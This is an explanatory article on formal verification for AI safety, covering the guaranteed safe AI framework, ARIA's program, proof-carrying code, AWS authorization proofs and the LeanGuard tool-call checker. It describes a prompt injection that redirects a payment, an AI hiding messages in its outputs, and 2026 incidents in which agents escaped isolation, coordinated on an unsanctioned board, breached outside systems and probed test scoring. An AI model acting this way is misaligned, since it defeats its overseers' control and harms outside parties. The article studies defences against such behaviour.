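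A second function adds an element to a list. Its first specification guaranteed only that some list would exist afterwards. The proof succeeded, but the result was useless for verifying other programs. If a program added two elements and then counted them, the specification was too weak to prove that the list was still short enough to count. The researchers noticed the gap only when they considered several calls in a row. Accord therefore also proves that the functions work together in the intended order, and it revises the specifications if they don't. Easier proofs make such checks practical, so they can improve specifications as well as increase the need for them.

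Proving can still be the harder part for AI systems. With the inexpensive model, the ordinary coding agents never finished the 25 functions, and Accord needed 15 billion tokens to finish them. Li and colleagues also report that running Rocq repeatedly takes a lot of time and memory. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks use different tasks, so they do not show how quickly the balance is shifting. They also measure proofs better than specifications, because a kernel can check proofs automatically, while specifications have to be compared with a known correct answer.

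The claim is most convincing when applied to people's time. For the SHA-256 functions, the human work that Li and colleagues recorded was reviewing whether the specifications matched the requirements. This review took between ten minutes and eight hours across their seven test cases, and they acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed something. Anthropic's project avoided most of this work by reusing existing tests, but proved weaker theorems as a result. Developers who want to prove more than the absence of crashes need people who understand both the software's purpose and the formal language.

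Anthropic and DeepMind both reported on their own models and had an interest in impressive results. This interest matters less for the proofs than for the reported effort behind them. DeepMind released its specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check the proofs in Lean without trusting the company. But a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing time the agents used or how often an expert had to step in.

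## Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs in the previous sections mostly concern programs. For an AI system that runs a factory or a power grid, people also need to know how its actions will affect the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proof to those effects. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

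Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe. Testers can miss serious faults, and a system might behave well only because it recognizes a test. They want developers to show, with numbers, that the risk is acceptably low, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

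### World model, safety specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI system meets the specification within the world model and issues a certificate that others can check. The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does.

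Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the specification should state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They say the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where it can't be exact.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
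|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

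"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and report how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, the true probability of failure within the world model cannot exceed the stated limit. According to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people can read the short program that checks the proof instead of the proof itself.

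A high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. For example, a verifier could produce a flawless proof about a level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, but the proof would provide little evidence about the real world.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the AI system to be safe whichever one the person does. The ACAS X proofs treated turning aircraft in a similar way.

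### A worked example: a power grid

A grid operator must constantly balance supply and demand. If a power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off customers. Suppose an AI system proposes every five minutes how much each plant should generate and how much battery power to hold in reserve. The example below uses a simplified grid and invented figures.

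The world model has three parts. Demand over the next five minutes can take any value between 17 and 19 gigawatts. There are 20 large plants, each supplying up to 1 gigawatt, and each has a 1 in 14,000 chance of failing during the five minutes, independently of the others. After a failure, the frequency falls at this rate until something replaces the lost power:

> rate of fall = 50 × lost power / (2 × energy stored in the rotating generators)

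With 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the loss of 1 gigawatt makes the frequency fall by 0.25 hertz per second.

The safety specification is that the chance of the frequency dropping below 49.5 hertz in the next five minutes is at most one in a million.

The AI system proposes a schedule with 1 gigawatt of battery power that can start within a second. The verifier then works through the cases:

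1. If no plant fails, the plants can match every level of demand in the range.
2. If one plant fails, the frequency falls by at most 0.25 hertz, to 49.75, before the batteries replace the lost power.
3. If two or more plants fail, the frequency may drop too far. There are 190 pairs of plants, so the chance of this is at most 190 × (1/14,000)², or about 0.97 in a million.

The schedule meets the specification, so the verifier issues a certificate. If the AI system had reserved only half a gigawatt, the second case would fail, because the frequency would keep falling after the batteries started. The verifier would reject the schedule, and the operator's ordinary control software would take over.

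The specification has to state the period its risk limit covers, because small risks add up. A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so a limit of 0.97 in a million for each one allows a risk of about 10% per year.

### The chance that the world model is wrong

The certificate limits the risk only within the world model. Write ε for that limit, and δ for the chance that the model is inadequate, meaning that something relevant to safety can happen in reality but not in the model. Harm can occur while the model is adequate, which has a chance of at most ε, or while it is inadequate, which has a chance of at most δ. Therefore:

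> chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

The sum from the first section also applies to the world model. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the sum is 1.0001%. A perfect proof (ε = 0) would lower it only to 1%, while halving δ would lower it to about 0.5%. A mistake in the safety specification would add another term.

The weakest assumption in the grid example is that plants fail independently. In August 2019 lightning struck a power line in England, and a gas power station and an offshore wind farm cut their output almost at once. Many small generators disconnected too. The total loss exceeded the operator's reserve, and about a million customers lost power. If one plant failure in a hundred in the example brought down a second plant, the chance of a double failure from this cause alone would be 20 × 1/14,000 × 1/100, or about 14 in a million. That is almost 15 times the limit on the certificate,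 although the proof would still be valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for a model that may go wrong at any step. If the chance of this is at most *q* per step, then a system with a proof meets its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least:

> (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance of failure at each step, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is 99% over 100 steps but only about 90% over 1,000. One proposed remedy is certificates that expire. If the AI system has no new certificate when the old one runs out, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This helps against errors that arise over time, but not against a permanent error, such as a false assumption of independence, which is present from the first step.

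An inadequate model does not always lead to harm, so engineers can lower the real risk without improving the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a run-time monitor and a trustworthy backup system. If these prevented harm in nine out of ten cases where the model was inadequate, the 1% in the example would fall to about 0.1%, a far larger reduction than a better proof could achieve.

The hardest part is estimating δ, since nobody has a list of what a model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to verify an AI system against many candidate models, weighted by plausibility. This accounts for known uncertainties but does not help if every candidate shares the same mistake.

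### Why the verifier need not examine the network's weights

A neural network consists of simple units connected by numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Large language models have billions or trillions of weights. Researchers have proved properties of much smaller networks.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for networks of this kind. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, each with 300 internal units and about 13,000 weights. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for giving no warning stays within a fixed limit. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so there are 2^300 combinations, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

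Many later tools calculate upper and lower limits for each unit over a range of inputs. This is faster, but the limits can be too loose. Suppose two units both return *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that uses only each unit's limits can show only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Such errors can grow from layer to layer until the tool can no longer prove anything useful.

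With larger networks, researchers have mostly tried to prove narrower properties. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The task was to prove that small changes to some or all of the pixels in one particular image would not change the classifier's answer. Such a proof does not cover other images. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these networks only had to pick the largest of a few numbers.

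Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to be useful. He added that these tools often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real network. The binary search bug came from the same kind of mismatch between the assumed computer and the real one.

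Even a tool that could handle a huge network would prove only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Whether an output harms someone also depends on what happens in the world afterwards.

The framework avoids the problem by checking the AI system's output. In the grid example, the verifier examines a schedule, which is a short list of numbers. The check doesn't depend on how many weights the AI system has or why it chose those numbers. Similarly, a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way however an AI prover found it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strong player's strategy. A world model may likewise be easier to understand than an AI system that acts well in that world.

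An untrusted AI system could still misuse its freedom to choose among acceptable outputs, for example by hiding a message in the choice. Supporters of the framework suggest requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one that satisfies the specification. The AI system could then only give the answer or withhold it. But most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so the specification would have to be much stricter.

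Some controllers have to react within milliseconds, which leaves no time to check each output. The verifier then has to check the controller's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that it may not be possible to find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes neural certificates, which build on an older idea called a Lyapunov function. Such a function *V* assigns a number to every state *s*, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The verifier checks two conditions for every state other than the target:

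> *V*(*s*) > 0 and *V*(*next*(*s*)) < *V*(*s*)

If a function *V* keeps decreasing as the system runs, and some technical conditions hold, the system approaches the target. AI can search for *V* by training a second network, and a mistake in the training doesn't invalidate the proof as long as the verifier checks the conditions correctly. The verifier still has to analyze the controller, but that network can be far smaller than a language model.

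Another option is to check only that the AI controller's next few steps leave the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. If this check fails, the backup takes over immediately. This approach requires a long-term proof only for the backup, not for the AI controller.

### Whether people can model the world well enough

Critics object that no physical system has a guarantee of the kind the framework promises. Drone makers cannot prove that their drones will never injure anyone, and carmakers cannot prove that a self-driving car will never crash, although such proofs would be extremely valuable. Engineers used formal tools to check the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance for bugs, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. The critics argue that if proofs about the physical world were practical, some would already exist.

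Such proofs exist for simple models of narrow tasks. The ACAS X proofs, for example, cover moving aircraft. But they hold only if pilots respond as the model assumes, so they show the limits of the approach as well as its feasibility. Proofs also took a lot of work in the past, which may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain why models of pilots or pedestrians remain so rough.

The sharpest disagreement concerns DNA synthesizers, machines that produce DNA to order and could help someone make a dangerous virus. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that these machines come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Other critics argue that predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating a whole human body over several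 years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Defenders of the framework answer that a synthesizer does not need to predict diseases. Biologists could list permitted or forbidden sequences, and engineers would then have to prove only that the machine follows the list. Dalrymple and colleagues include a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their near-term examples, and this is a realistic goal. But they also describe an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The objection applies in full to that proposal, because the system's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

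For such cases, defenders rely on conservative models. They say a model can rule out infection without predicting a patient's symptoms, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. However, the argument assumes that biologists can predict these interactions reliably, which is a large research problem. It also covers only infection, while the specification of Dalrymple and colleagues includes toxic substances.

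A model that allows for too many failures can also make the AI system less useful. If the grid model allowed any three plants to fail at any time, the AI system would have to hold 3 gigawatts in reserve, and if it allowed all 20 to fail, the verifier would reject every schedule. The approach depends on finding a description broad enough to include what really happens, yet narrow enough to let the AI system do something useful. This seems plausible for power grids, because engineers built them and have measured them for decades. Nobody has shown that it can be done for the human body or for open-ended conversation.

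Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that accurate world models must be possible if AI can become dangerous in the most worrying ways. Those scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires accurate predictions. This argument has two weaknesses. The accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people cannot audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can model human behavior in a way that is both understandable and highly accurate. Ruling out harm is also harder than causing it, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI system might choose, while an attacker needs only one that works.

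### Whether the framework only moves the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds calls formal verification an important part of a wider effort, but complains mainly that some papers claim too much. Someone who divides the safety problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier has, in his words, "just moved it around a bit", and still has to convince others that the model matches reality. Cantwell Smith made a similar point about early-warning systems in 1985, and Fetzer about programs in 1988. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see direct work on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not be a problem.

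Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. For example, a company that tests its AI system assumes that real use will resemble the tests, but it may never write this down. If it does, regulators and outside experts can challenge the assumption.

The bound ε + δ shows the limits of this reply. A proof lowers ε, but writing down an assumption lowers δ only when somebody who knows the subject reads it, finds the mistake and corrects it. Threat modeling also lowers δ, and the two methods work well together because a modeler can use a list of threats to decide what to include. The reply is therefore a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't refute the claim that most of the difficulty lies there. A certificate with a precise figure may also mislead people, since someone who reads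 "one in a million" may not ask about the 1% that the figure leaves out.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that safe tools can replace more general AI. He expects conventional software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The framework partly avoids this problem, because a learned system can still search for solutions while the verifier only checks them. His stronger objection is that people can turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A verifier protects people only if they send every action through it, which no proof can ensure.

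Defenders accept that the framework has a limited scope. They recommend it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, since nobody can state formally which conversations are harmful, or for tasks that depend on what particular people do. The narrow scope makes the proposal more feasible but weakens the original case for it, because Dalrymple and colleagues presented the framework as a response to AI systems that might threaten human survival. Defenders answer that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that well-protected infrastructure would give a hostile AI system fewer ways to do damage.

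Proponents also expect AI to help write the models, for example by suggesting changes or producing counterexamples that reveal a gap. Critics accepted early on that AI would help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would help with models. They argued that if help with models required an AI system far beyond human ability, it would come too late. The results of 2026 support the optimists on proofs, but the evidence on models is weaker. DeepMind's agents wrote a description of a phone processor's instruction set, but Arm had designed and documented those instructions, and no such documentation exists for a cell or an economy.

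Several of these disagreements are empirical, so experience could settle them:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can a model be cautious and still useful? | Years of operating certified systems, with a record of events that the model had excluded |
| Does AI speed up modeling as much as proving? | The time experts need to model a physical system, and the errors they make, with and without AI |
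| Can a system with a verifier compete? | The same AI system's performance on the same task with and without the verifier |

How much risk a society should accept is a question of values. Whether to call a system "guaranteed" is also partly a question of values when the guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into developing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI program. David Dalrymple designed the program and was its first director. Ammann, who also contributed to the 2024 framework, later took over. The program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

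ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning research to create AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. ARIA hoped that if the applications worked, people would agree that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

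ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects. Their joint task is to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and certificates. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), another £14.2 million was available for software developers to build the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams joined the applications part, two of them led by Oxford.

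ARIA then changed the plan several times:

- In November 2025 it canceled the machine learning part, for which it had reserved £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and he would probably have rejected all the applicants. The money went to the tools.
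- It later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and moved the focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page gives the reason. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved this wrong. The nine existing projects were to continue to their planned end.
- In May 2026 it published a new plan, in which Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient.

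The last change is relevant to Hatfield-Dodds' argument about tools and agents. The original plan depended on companies and governments agreeing to use gatekeepers, and ARIA no longer counts on that agreement.

For the cybersecurity work, ARIA offered each team £2.5–3.5 million to build verified software or hardware, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA chose eight projects, with total funding of £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose operators now send signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

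According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program, teams build in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. As in DARPA's helicopter trials, the attackers can exploit anything that the proof's assumptions leave out, so their results will be evidence about δ as well as the proofs.

The program has produced less for physical systems. The example ARIA highlights on its program page is a medicine supply project led by the start-up HASH. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is preparatory work, and ARIA mentions no physical system in its account that runs under a certificate.

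ARIA said it turned to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress. It did not cite a failure to model the physical world, so the change does not prove the critics right, but it does postpone the most important test, which is whether such modelling can succeed. In cybersecurity, the world model is mainly a model of the machine and a description of the attacker, both of which engineers already know how to write. The new plan leaves open how quickly the methods can spread to other fields and whether ARIA will fund another round of applications in 2027.

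## Proofs for the software and hardware that AI systems run on

ARIA's new plan concentrates on software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a more ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want computers, laboratory machines and weapons to refuse any program or action that comes without a proof of its safety. They had in mind AI systems that are more capable than any person and might be hostile.

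Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, an untrusted AI system may write both a program and the proof that it is safe, but people write the specification and the proof checker. They give the example of a roughly 300-line Python program that checks proofs written in the Metamath language.

They don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks. They would use a network to discover how to do a task, then have another AI system rewrite what it learned as ordinary code. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved in Dafny that the method adds any two numbers correctly. Doing the same for a language model would be much harder, because people already knew the rule that this network had learned.

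### Proof-carrying code

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which is code delivered with a proof that the recipient checks before running it. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how an operating-system kernel could use it to accept programs from untrusted sources. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described the method in more detail:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
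2. The producer compiles the program, proves that the machine code follows the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The recipient uses the code and the policy to compute the formula that the proof has to establish, then checks the proof against that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the recipient can run the program any number of times without further checks.

In step 3 the recipient computes the formula, so the producer cannot substitute an easier theorem. Suppose an application supplies a filter that picks out certain network packets, and the filter runs inside the operating-system kernel. The policy allows it to read only the packet's own bytes, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, and guarantees that *n* is at least 64. If the filter reads byte 23, the formula is:

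> For every *n*: if *n* ≥ 64, then 23 < *n*.

The proof takes one line. If an attacker changes the filter so that it reads byte 90, the recipient gets a different formula:

> For every *n*: if *n* ≥ 64, then 90 < *n*.

This is false when *n* is 64, so a sound checker will reject any supposed proof of it. An attacker could change both the code and the proof so that the check still succeeds, but then the new program follows the policy too. Necula concluded that tampering is always either detected or harmless, but the check rules out only the harms that the policy covers. For example, a filter that discarded every packet would pass a policy that covers only memory.

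Necula's packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language that operating systems used at the time. The recipient of a filter still has to trust the safety policy and the proof checker, and the safety theorem assumes that the processor behaves like Necula's model of it. He doubted that people could prove large programs safe by hand and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs. AI provers have made this difficulty less of an obstacle, as Anthropic's proofs about fuzz tests suggest.

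### Provably compliant hardware and contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the same check to physical devices. They use the term "provably compliant hardware" for a device that provably meets a formal specification. For example, a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large AI systems, might run only programs that carry a suitable proof. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows an action, such as a drone taking off. A "provable meta-contract" controls how people can change the other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

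They suggest several uses:

- A GPU could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, so that a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them.
- An AI program could have an expiry date, which a clock in the hardware would enforce.
- Hardware with a satellite positioning receiver could refuse to work outside a permitted area.

They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then protect GPUs and the factories that make them. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow a common standard. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that provable contracts should replace regulation based on legal liability, because a very capable AI system could hide where it came from.

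### Whether anything can do what is provably impossible

A safety theorem applies only while its assumptions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible." This is true of theorems, but an attacker can still try to make a theorem's assumptions false, and a more intelligent attacker will probably be better at it. An attacker facing a verified program therefore has to look for weaknesses in the assumptions and the specification instead of in the program.

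The specification can be a problem even in simple cases. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a stolen password is a valid credential, so a system could meet this specification and still let a thief in.

They also argue that proof is the only path to safety, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI system might find. This inference works for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description, because a checker could in principle examine every state. If the description is incomplete, the proof may be missing only because of what the description leaves out, since the violation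 might occur only in a machine that fits the description but differs from the real one. If a description of a locked door omits the strength of the bolt, nobody can prove that the door will stay shut, even though the real bolt may be strong enough.

Tegmark goes further in his talk and describes the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. A more immediate problem is that engineers' models omit things that people already understand, as Spectre showed.

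Physical tampering is the hardest case. Someone who can open a device may be able to alter or replace the chip that checks the proofs, and the theorem about the original chip doesn't apply to the altered one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy could probably destroy any piece of hardware. Their answer is to make tampering useless to the attacker:

- Sensors for changes in temperature, radiation, pressure and so on would detect an intrusion.
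- The device would then erase its cryptographic keys, and in some cases destroy dangerous material that it contains.
- Networks of devices would keep working safely when an attacker disables some of them.
- Secure factories and designs that are easy to inspect would make it harder to hide a backdoor in a chip.

Existing products use some of these methods. But the sensors are physical devices too, so a proof about them needs its own assumptions about what an attacker can do. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, and list this as an open problem. They also acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger the self-destruction to disable a device. Their claim is much more convincing for an AI system that can only send data to a device, although hardware leaks and memory faults can matter even then.

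### Access-control decisions at Amazon

Engineers have already proved more limited properties of software that could surround an AI system, such as the isolation between programs on the seL4 microkernel. That isolation depends on the permissions each program has, and therefore also on the software that grants or refuses access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has verified parts of two systems that do this. Cedar is an open-source language for access rules. Each rule either permits or forbids certain requests, and the engine combines them like this:

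> A request is allowed exactly when at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,673-line Lean model of Cedar. The team proved, among other things, that the order of the rules never affects the decision. But the theorems cover only the model, and AWS customers use a separate 15,693-line Rust program. The team compares the two every day on millions of randomly generated inputs. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 through random testing.

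Some of the proofs concern Cedar's validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision, so a misspelled name in a forbid rule could cancel the prohibition without anyone noticing. The team proved that in the Lean model, a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error, such as a reference to a missing attribute, as long as requests have the declared format. Tests of the same property in the Rust program found three bugs.

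AWS's own authorization engine, which controls access to more than 200 services and handles a billion requests a second, has a proof closer to the running code. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced an older Java engine over four years. AWS wrote the new engine in Dafny, proved that it meets its specification, and translated it into Java. The specification and proofs take up 11,570 lines, and the engine takes up 2,751.

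The new engine had to make the same decisions as the old one because customers relied on them. To check this, the team ran both engines on real requests throughout 2023, while the old one still made the decisions. They started with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased to 100%. The comparison revealed unusual cases that the specification had described incorrectly, so a proof alone would not have prevented those differences. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at the current rate. AWS introduced the new engine in 2024 and reports that it is three times faster.

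The proof still relies on 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's libraries and on a correct translation from Dafny to Java. AWS made the translated code readable so that its engineers could review it. Anyone can rerun Cedar's proofs and tests, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Amazon's customer traffic.

An authorization engine with no bugs will still grant the wrong access if the customer's rules are wrong. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that administrators often struggle to tell whether a policy permits exactly what they intended. Language models explained policies fluently but not reliably. Their tool calculates which requests a policy allows and summarizes them in readable form. In a user study, it raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

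### Limits on the tools an agent may call

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a function that changes a customer's order. A program between the agent and its tools can check each call, whatever led the agent to make it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker, with a policy written in Lean. In one example, text hidden in a tool's output instructs the agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card does not belong to the customer's account.

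LeanGuard allows a call only if a permit rule applies, every requirement is met, no forbid rule applies, and no error occurs. Unlike Cedar, it therefore refuses a request when it cannot evaluate a relevant rule. Requirements can also refer to earlier events, for example that the agent looked up an order before changing it. The researchers proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy.

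The researchers tested LeanGuard with five language models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data without LeanGuard, and none with it. This result was almost certain in advance, because the researchers counted violations with the same policy that LeanGuard enforces. They also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the original written policy. The share of conversations in which it found a violation fell from 9.7% to 6.5% when LeanGuard also told the agents why it had refused a call. An audit of the remaining cases found mistakes by the judge, requirements missing from the Lean policy, and false records of customer consent.

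LeanGuard's effect on task completion depended on the policy. In the customer service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with LeanGuard and its explanations, not a significant difference. In another set of tests, where attackers tried to make agents misuse their tools, LeanGuard let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection came from blocking useful work along with the attacks. In the telecom tests, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, agents did as well with LeanGuard as without it.

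The guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through LeanGuard and the information LeanGuard receives about accounts and customers is accurate. LeanGuard also cannot prevent harm from what an agent writes. Attacks that relied on the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer service and travel tests, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

### Checking a language model's answers

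AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a language model's answers against a company's rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains the process:

1. A customer uploads a document, such as a policy on employee benefits.
2. Language models turn it into formal rules and variables, which the customer reviews and tests.
3. Language models translate each answer into the same variables.
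4. A logical tool checks whether the translated answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

The last step is mathematical, but its result depends on the accuracy of the translations before it. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI for finance, the product uses a method from Sam Bayless and colleagues in which language models produce formulas for a logic solver. A result of "valid" covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may approve the claim. The checks don't block answers, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with the result.

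In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Read literally, this means the checks recognize at best 99% of correct answers, but it doesn't establish how many wrong answers they approve. If a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, a tool that approved 891 of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones would still match the description.

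In 2025, Bayless and colleagues reported a more useful measurement: a "soundness" of over 99% on their benchmarks, which means that the method rarely called a statement valid when it was not. If AWS's figure refers to this measure, its wording is misleading. A tool can also have high soundness and still reject many correct answers, since one that approved nothing would be perfectly sound. Neither figure predicts the results for a customer's own rules. AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that result quality depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

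### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show which of these proofs would have been relevant. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses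 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The published causes point to three kinds of problem, although some incidents may involve more than one:

- **Software faults.** The failed internet restriction in September may belong here. If the software did not enforce its specification, a proof could have excluded the fault. If it did enforce the specification but left another route open, a proof would only have confirmed that the software worked as specified.
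- **Wrong configuration.** Anthropic's three breaches happened during misconfigured tests. A proof about the isolation software would not have helped, because correct software still applies the wrong settings. A tool could have checked the settings themselves against a rule such as "no test machine can reach the internet", provided that someone had written the rule and the tool examined the settings actually in use.
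- **Permissions nobody had specified.** The message board in the July incident probably belongs here. Nobody had approved it, yet the agents could all read and write there. An isolation theorem like seL4's would allow such communication if the agents had permission to use a shared resource. To prevent it, the designers would have had to identify every such resource and decide who could use it.

A checker like LeanGuard might have stopped some of these actions, but only if all of the agents' network access went through it. Ensuring that would require proving or testing the surrounding system as well as the checker. The checker's policy would also have had to cover unexpected behavior. METR concluded that the main aim of the July attack seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, which is not an obvious reason to break into another company.

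## Proofs as evidence in elections and courts

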